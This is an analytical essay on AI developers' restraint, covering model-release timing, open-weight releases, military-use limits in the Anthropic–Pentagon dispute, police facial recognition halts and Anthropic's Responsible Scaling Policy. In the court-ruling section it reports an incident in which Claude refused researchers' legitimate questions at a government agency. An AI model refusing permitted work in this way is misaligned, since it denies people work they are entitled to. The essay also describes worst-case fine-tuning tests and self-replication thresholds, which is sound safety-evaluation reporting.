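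Anthropic released Claude the same month. *Core Views on AI Safety* says it did so because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed, so deploying it would do less to accelerate the field. Amodei told Time in 2024 that he suspected holding Claude back had been right, but that it was not clear-cut. Anthropic is a stronger example than Google of restraint that required a sacrifice, because it gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT. Concern for reputation alone doesn't explain its decision, since few people had heard of the company.

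Neither decision could do much to establish a norm. Rivals knew that LaMDA existed, but they could not tell whether Google held it back out of concern about harm, embarrassment or its search business. The public did not know about the first Claude. A rival can't respond to restraint it doesn't know about, so in the arithmetic of the first-mover reply *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and only the direct benefit *b* remains. That benefit may have been a few months without a chatbot race. Everyone could see ChatGPT, and it changed what Google did almost at once.

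### LLaMA's leak and the return of open weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Solaiman had warned that month that restricting a downloadable model is unreliable, because researchers share files with one another and the developer can't monitor them all. About a week after the launch, somebody posted LLaMA's weights online for anyone to download.

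*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta at first fought to have the leaked copies taken down, then on 18 July released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download. The leak had shown that choosing who may download a model gives little lasting control, though Meta could still have kept Llama 2 on its own servers, as OpenAI did with its models. Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes tests before the release in which more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke harmful answers.

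On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes of 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI (2024) had told the US government that anyone testing such a model should allow for what a malicious person could turn it into by further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers did this themselves, training the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level at which the company's safety policy required stronger safeguards.

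The researchers also compared it with open-weight models that other developers, several of them Chinese, had already published. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. This comparison is a sensible way to measure the harm a release would add. It also makes the argument that "someone else will build it" part of the safety test, because each open release raises the level of capability that the next developer can match while adding little new danger.

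Testing before release thus continued after 2019, but the waits between release stages ended. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more rigorously than it had tested GPT-2, and in July 2025 it postponed the launch to make time for more tests. Commey counts 264 days from GPT-2's announcement to the release of its largest version, and none for gpt-oss or for Llama 3.1, a later Meta model. OpenAI published both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day, so anything its testers had missed was already in the copies other people had downloaded.

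## Limits on military use at Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

A developer can sell a model widely and still forbid certain uses. Google did so in 2018, when it promised not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic did so in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was the customer in both cases and could turn to other suppliers.

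### Project Maven and the protest at Google

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that would mark vehicles, people and buildings in the footage for analysts. Google joined as a subcontractor that September without announcing it. In an email that the New York Times later published, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI if they publicised the contract.

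Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and that its purpose was non-offensive. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". They wrote that the participation of rivals like Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work any less risky for Google, which depended on its users' trust. About a dozen employees resigned.

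On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Managers had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails obtained by journalists gave a figure of at least $15 million and included a forecast of growth to as much as $250 million a year. Google did not end the work early. According to The Intercept, Google told employees in 2019 that the company taking over would run part of the project on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

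### What the 2018 principles ruled out

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published AI principles that listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue. The first was technology likely to cause overall harm. The second was weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The third was surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and the fourth was technology whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

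Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles could be read to allow more. A program that recognises vehicles in video has many purposes, and Google had already described Maven as non-offensive, so a manager could have argued that Maven complied. Google did not specify which norms the surveillance clause referred to. The clause on overall harm allowed a risky project if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google judged its own compliance and could rewrite the principles at any time.

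In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much Google gave up, because a company that can't meet a contract's requirements loses little by not bidding.

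### The companies that carried on

A week after Google left the JEDI competition, Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told a conference that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. On 26 October Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, including Microsoft's. Some Microsoft employees had published an open letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI. Smith offered to help staff who objected to military projects move to other work. Microsoft bid despite the letter and won the contract in 2019.

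Other companies took over Google's part in Maven. Journalists reported in 2019 that Anduril, a defence start-up, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, were working on it. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million in Maven contracts after Google left. In 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project.

Google's two largest competitors in cloud computing did not follow its example, and its restraint gave them a chance to present themselves as the more dependable suppliers. They did stop selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, but under different pressures. Google also moved closer to the Pentagon. The department cancelled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022, while Google's weapons pledge was still in force, it made Google one of four companies eligible for work under a replacement worth up to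 $9 billion.

### Three developers loosen their rules

By 2023 two other developers had similar written bans. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications, and Meta's terms for its Llama models ruled out military use and espionage. Neither company is known to have credited Google.

OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It still prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons or to harm people, but said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency. In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta's terms had banned military use,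 but anyone could download the model, so the ban restrained only users who chose to follow it.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications that it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a post. They wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that supports national security. Google's new principles include commitments to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they don't explicitly rule out weapons or surveillance.

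The three companies loosened their rules within thirteen months, but they had common reasons to do so, and the timing alone doesn't show imitation. The war in Ukraine had shown what cheap autonomous systems could do, American politicians were increasingly worried about China, and language models had become useful to the military, which had a very large budget. Google cited the geopolitical reasons and named no competitor. If Google had still been keeping its pledge in the hope that others would follow, the changes at OpenAI and Meta gave it little reason to expect that they would.

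### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where Claude helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

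The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides. In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans had always been in its contracts with the department.

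Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law lagged behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population at once. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He accepted that weapons which select and attack targets without a human might one day be critical to national defence, but thought that current models made too many mistakes. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

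The department's broader complaint was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. He feared that the company might interfere during a war. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

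### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

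Scientific American reported that an unnamed official had already told Axios the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price". At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

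Hegseth formalised the designation under two laws on 3 March. Yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was also discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with the company, and the California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Officials evidently did not regard other developers' models as perfect substitutes, despite what Hegseth had said about other vendors.

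### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two match Anthropic's. OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

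The published contract clauses are narrower than the red lines. They begin by permitting use "for all lawful purposes", and they bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for the department's directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

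The first version of the surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. Critics thought this added little to what the law already required. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including tracking people through commercially acquired data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

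| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where current law permits it | After 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | None that select and attack targets without a human, until models are reliable enough | None directed independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
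| Enforcement | Contract terms, with no view of the department's prompts and no control over a deployed model | Contract terms, plus OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. The California court found that Anthropic's limits in its defence work were purely contractual, because the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud under its own filters, so it has some chance of noticing a breach. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the contract does not allow. That restriction rules out drones that must fly without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working data link. Preventing that depends on OpenAI's filters and staff.

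Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to employees, which The Information published and the government later used in court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in early March that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, suggested that OpenAI had until then been content to leave the burden of classified work to Anthropic. OpenAI says it had held off because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms.

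### Google, xAI and the rivals' employees

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok models on classified systems, Axios reported in February 2026. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". According to that report, the contract states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. A statement of intention of this kind names Anthropic's two concerns without giving Google Anthropic's right to refuse.

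Anthropic found more support among its rivals' staff. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on military use of Google's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A few thousand employees had been able to end a contract in 2018, but this time Google signed anyway. Its managers no longer had a published ban to uphold, and they had just watched the government try to shut a competitor out of the market.

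### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The law behind that designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic was one. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use.

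The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied a procurement law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as accepting that the company acted "with noble intentions", but this made no difference under the majority's reading of the law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California judge had discounted that incident because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic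 had promptly helped fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted against Anthropic. The California judge concluded that it was punishing the company's speech, and that officials would probably have made a quiet deal with the company afterwards. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. majority concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. The D.C. finding is worse for other developers, because it means a company can be excluded even if it keeps its objections private. The California finding offers them little reassurance either, since restraint can't spread unless developers publicise it.

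On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as in force. The California injunction still blocks the wider ban.

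### Whether a developer should set such limits

Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that democracies need military AI. Amodei argued for it, and wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI argued that the armed forces need strong models because potential adversaries are adopting them. One version of the "someone else will build it" argument is that if a careful developer withdraws altogether, the military will use another supplier's model, which may be less reliable or have fewer safeguards. The history of Maven supports the first part of this argument, that the military will turn to another supplier.

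The Pentagon's defenders also made an argument about authority, that an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights and a company does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objected to a supplier that takes the business but reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be certain what the product will do. This worry is reasonable for a model that might refuse an order during an operation. It is weaker for a limit that both sides agreed to in a contract, since commanders know the limit and can buy something else for the prohibited task.

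The case for limits is strongest where the law is absent or out of date. If the government may lawfully buy location records on millions of people, then "all lawful uses" includes having a model analyse them, without any court having to consider whether it should. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that the customer may not. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. But a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation, because it protects Americans only from surveillance that uses that supplier's model, and only until the department signs with another supplier.

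### Comparing the two cases

Google's pledge did not lead Microsoft or Amazon to adopt similar limits. The evidence that Anthropic influenced a rival is stronger. OpenAI addressed Anthropic's two objections by name, and its amendment of 2 March covered commercially acquired data, the example Amodei had used four days earlier. OpenAI described its red lines as generally shared among frontier developers, so it might have asked for some version of them anyway. But the more specific wording on purchased data is hard to explain without the dispute.

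That wording probably cost OpenAI little, since by the company's account the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Google's decision in 2018 cost it somewhat more, because it gave up a small contract that might have grown, though by then keeping the contract would have meant losing engineers. Anthropic's limits were clearly a binding constraint, because the company kept them after the government had told it what the penalty would be. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made that forecast as a litigant, and the court's injunction in March prevented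 much of the damage.

A rival that sees the government punish the first developer may become less willing to insist on the same terms. In the first-mover reply's arithmetic, *q*₁ would then be lower than *q*₀, and the first developer would have to subtract this effect on the rival from the direct benefit of its restraint. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. It is unknown whether any developer dropped a demand for this reason, because negotiations over classified contracts are mostly secret.

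Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, and ended without a public breach or a government order. Anthropic's limits were still in place in late November 2026, after nine months of open conflict, but they were much narrower. Google had ruled out weapons as a category, while Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState, for weapons development. Anthropic did object to fully autonomous weapons, but said the objection would apply only until the technology improved. If every rival had copied Anthropic's terms in 2026, the industry would still have been promising less than Google had in 2018.

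## The 2020 halt in sales of facial recognition to police

Amazon and Microsoft did not follow Google's weapons pledge, but both refused to sell facial recognition to police in June 2020. Days earlier, IBM had announced that it was leaving much of the facial recognition business. The three decisions look like a norm spreading quickly, but they also came at the height of the protests over the murder of George Floyd, after years of research showing that such software made more mistakes with dark-skinned people.

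Facial recognition software compares the measurements of one face with those of others. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored picture, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. A one-to-many search looks for a face in a database, which lets police identify a stranger in a photograph.

### Three announcements in four days

A white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress about police reform and racial equality. He announced that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest move yet by a big technology firm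 against discriminatory uses of the technology. The letter did not define "general purpose". IBM would continue to support existing clients, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, the facial recognition service it sells through its cloud business, for one year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon made an exception for organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

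Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Washington Post event that the company would not sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The refusal had no end date, but it did not cover police in other countries. FedScoop reported that when asked about federal law enforcement in another interview, Smith said only that no federal agency was using the product and that Microsoft would not supply it where it would lead to bias.

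### The Gender Shades audits

The best-known evidence of bias came from Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They used photographs of members of parliaments, chosen so that women and people with darker skin each made up nearly half.

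MIT News reported that none of the programs misidentified the gender of more than 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* adds that two of the programs were wrong about more than 46 per cent of the women with the darkest skin, little better than random guessing.

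Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*, adding Amazon and a small company, Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
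|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the first study released better versions of their programs within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini thought that naming several competitors at once had helped, because none wanted to be the one that failed to respond. Amazon's program, which the first study had not named, misjudged 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. But nobody had measured Amazon's program in 2017, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from being named.

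In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms on matching faces, a task closer to identifying a suspect than guessing gender is. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Police who rely on a false match may arrest the wrong person.

### IBM's example and the protests

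The timing is the main reason to think that IBM influenced Amazon and Microsoft. For two weeks after Floyd's death, none of the three companies announced a limit, and then all of them did within four days. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties organisation, had revealed two years earlier that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police and had led a coalition against the sales ever since, but Amazon announced its limit only two days after IBM's letter. Bekker (2020) reported that the moves by IBM and Amazon then led critics to call on Microsoft to act as well. Restraint could plausibly spread this way, because campaigners can point to one company's concession when they press the next.

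The protests could have produced the same sequence by prompting each company separately. On 8 June, the day of IBM's letter, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the facial recognition company Clearview AI about the danger that police would use its product against protesters (Markey, 2020), so at least one senator had connected the protests with facial recognition without IBM's example. In its statement, Amazon said that Congress had appeared ready to act "in recent days" and did not mention IBM. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* noted that the company did not explain why it had acted then (Pisani, 2020).

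Research on bias gave campaigners a specific complaint backed by measurements. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the halt to both that research and years of pressure from civil society and investors. But the research can't explain why the halt came in 2020. The Gender Shades figures had been public for more than two years by then, and Microsoft had almost closed its gap on that test by August 2018.

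Two earlier examples of restraint did not set off a rush like that of June 2020. Google's 2018 pledge also covered some kinds of surveillance, and in 2019 Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, came out against facial recognition, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*. A respected company's example was evidently not enough without the protests. It is harder to judge whether the protests would have been enough without IBM, because IBM acted only two weeks after they began.

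The terms show little sign that the companies copied one another. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law was in place. Amazon's and Microsoft's announcements were the most alike, since both were waiting for Congress to act, but both companies had already called for regulation.

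Smith said that Microsoft was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). IBM and Amazon therefore can't have made Microsoft stop such sales, though they probably hastened its public promise. Amazon did have police customers. The protests probably made some concession from Amazon likely, and IBM's letter probably brought it forward. If Amazon would have acted later that month anyway, IBM's letter gained a few weeks of restraint, but if the protests would have faded first, its influence was much larger. Testimony from inside Amazon, like the interviews Shevlane gathered about GPT-2, could settle which is right.

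### What became of the three promises

Advocacy groups dismissed Amazon's one-year pause as a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, 2020). But in May 2021, shortly before the pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). The moratorium is still in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published in May 2026.

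Those terms are narrower than the phrase "police use" suggests. They cover only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and they exempt searches for missing people. A separate clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations. These include requirements that a trained person examine a match before acting on it and that the agency publish a description of how it uses the system. The clause may be left over from before the moratorium, or it may mean that Amazon does not count every agency that investigates crimes as a police department.

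Computer Weekly recounts that in January 2024 FedScoop found a Justice Department inventory showing that the FBI was using Amazon's Rekognition in a programme called Project Tyr. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*, the department's contracts reportedly sidestepped Amazon's moratorium. In Britain, a former employee alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to law enforcement there. Amazon maintains that it has kept its moratorium worldwide and does not let police use the face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

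Microsoft tightened its rules. Its policy page, which dates the ban to 11 June 2020, prohibits use of its Azure face recognition service "by or for" US police departments, so a contractor can't run searches on a department's behalf (Microsoft). In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access and state their purpose. In May 2024 it extended the ban to its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*). It also barred police worldwide from using that service to identify people in real time through body-worn or dashboard cameras.

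Microsoft reported in 2023 that it had vetoed a Californian police department's request for real-time recognition through such cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. This is the clearest sign that the company gave up business, though the value of that business is unknown.

IBM, which had acted first, moved furthest from its promise. Later in 2020 it signed a £7 million contract with Britain's Home Office to build an interface for searching police databases, including with an existing biometric algorithm (Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*). In 2023 it took a £54.7 million Home Office contract for a national system that would match fingerprints, and later faces, for immigration officials and police. Wilding pointed out in *IBM promised to back off facial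 recognition* that this meant one-to-many matching. In September 2020 IBM had described that type as the most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling.

IBM denied that the contract conflicted with its commitments. Its spokesman said the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the British system would compare suspects with stored records and could not process video, so police could not use it to scan crowds. That is a real difference from live surveillance. But if "general purpose" excludes a system built for one government's police and immigration services, IBM's 2020 promise allowed much of what its readers thought it ruled out. Campaigners at Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK considered the contract a breach.

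Amazon and Microsoft kept their limits after IBM signed, as both confirmed to Wilding in 2023. Hugging Face's promise to hold back its language models had lasted only as long as OpenAI's example, but Amazon and Microsoft evidently had their own reasons to continue. One reason may be that the limits cost them little.

### Clearview AI and the other specialist vendors

The companies that depended most on facial recognition did not join the halt, though they had seen the same protests and the same three announcements. Clearview AI, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police, and several executives at such firms attributed their larger rivals' decisions to politics. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could drop police customers and keep most of their business, which a policing scandal might have damaged, whereas a specialist would have lost some of its main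 customers.

Unlike the larger companies, Clearview also let police search for people who had never been arrested, because it had collected billions of photographs from social media without asking the people in them. Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn demanded that Clearview delete the pictures, but it did not comply. SecurityWeek reported that the company claimed 600 law enforcement agencies as customers worldwide.

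Clearview's business grew after the halt. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, confirmed that use of its software jumped the day after the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, as police tried to identify the rioters (ID Tech Wire). The Record later reported that police searches had doubled and that, by Ton-That's figures, the database had grown from 40 billion to 50 billion images in less than a year.

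The evidence here doesn't show whether American police overall ran more or fewer facial recognition searches after June 2020, because many agencies don't disclose what they use. BuzzFeed News asked public bodies whether their staff had tried Clearview, and most of them (1,159) did not answer. Agencies that admitted their staff had tried it often said that superiors had not known. Clearview's growth makes a large overall drop in searches unlikely, though some of its new searches may have replaced searches with other products.

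Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had little police business in Europe to give up. The group AlgorithmWatch found at least ten police forces there using facial recognition, but Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the journalist who did the research, told SecurityWeek he had never seen a police contract with any of the three companies.

Even if IBM deserves full credit for persuading Microsoft and Amazon, the harm their restraint prevented (*B* in the first-mover reply's arithmetic) was small, because Microsoft had no American police customers and Amazon's could go to a specialist. The restraint probably still did some good. Amazon sells many other services to police, and without the moratorium it could have offered face searches to departments that already had accounts with it. That would have made the technology easy to get for forces that had never sought out a company like Clearview.

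Smith recognised the problem on the day of his announcement. If all the responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", he said, they would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens. He concluded that Microsoft should press Congress for a law. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already restricted their own agencies' use of facial recognition, whichever company supplied it. But The Record reported that police departments under a ban repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A national law could have prevented this. Amazon had allowed Congress a year to write one, and almost six years later AWS still called the halt a moratorium in its terms.

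## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy spread to other developers

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from a major developer. Such a framework sets out how a company will test its strongest models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if it could not protect them from theft, and to hold back finished models if it could not prevent people from using them to cause a catastrophe. Unlike the limits on police sales, these promises could interrupt a developer's whole business. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks.

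### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The policy dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its newest model, at ASL-2 because any help it gave with bioweapons beyond what a search engine offers was too unreliable to be useful.

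A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model would cross Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could operate and copy itself without human help. Anthropic also counted abilities that someone could bring out by modifying the model for less than 1 per cent of its training cost, since someone who stole the model could probably remove its safety training for that amount.

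ASL-3 required two kinds of safeguard. Before training an ASL-3 model further, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and even governments would find the theft expensive. It could release the model only if world-class experts, after dozens of hours on each dangerous subject, failed to get seriously useful help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

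Pausing does little good if the company discovers the danger too late, so Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one round of tests, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

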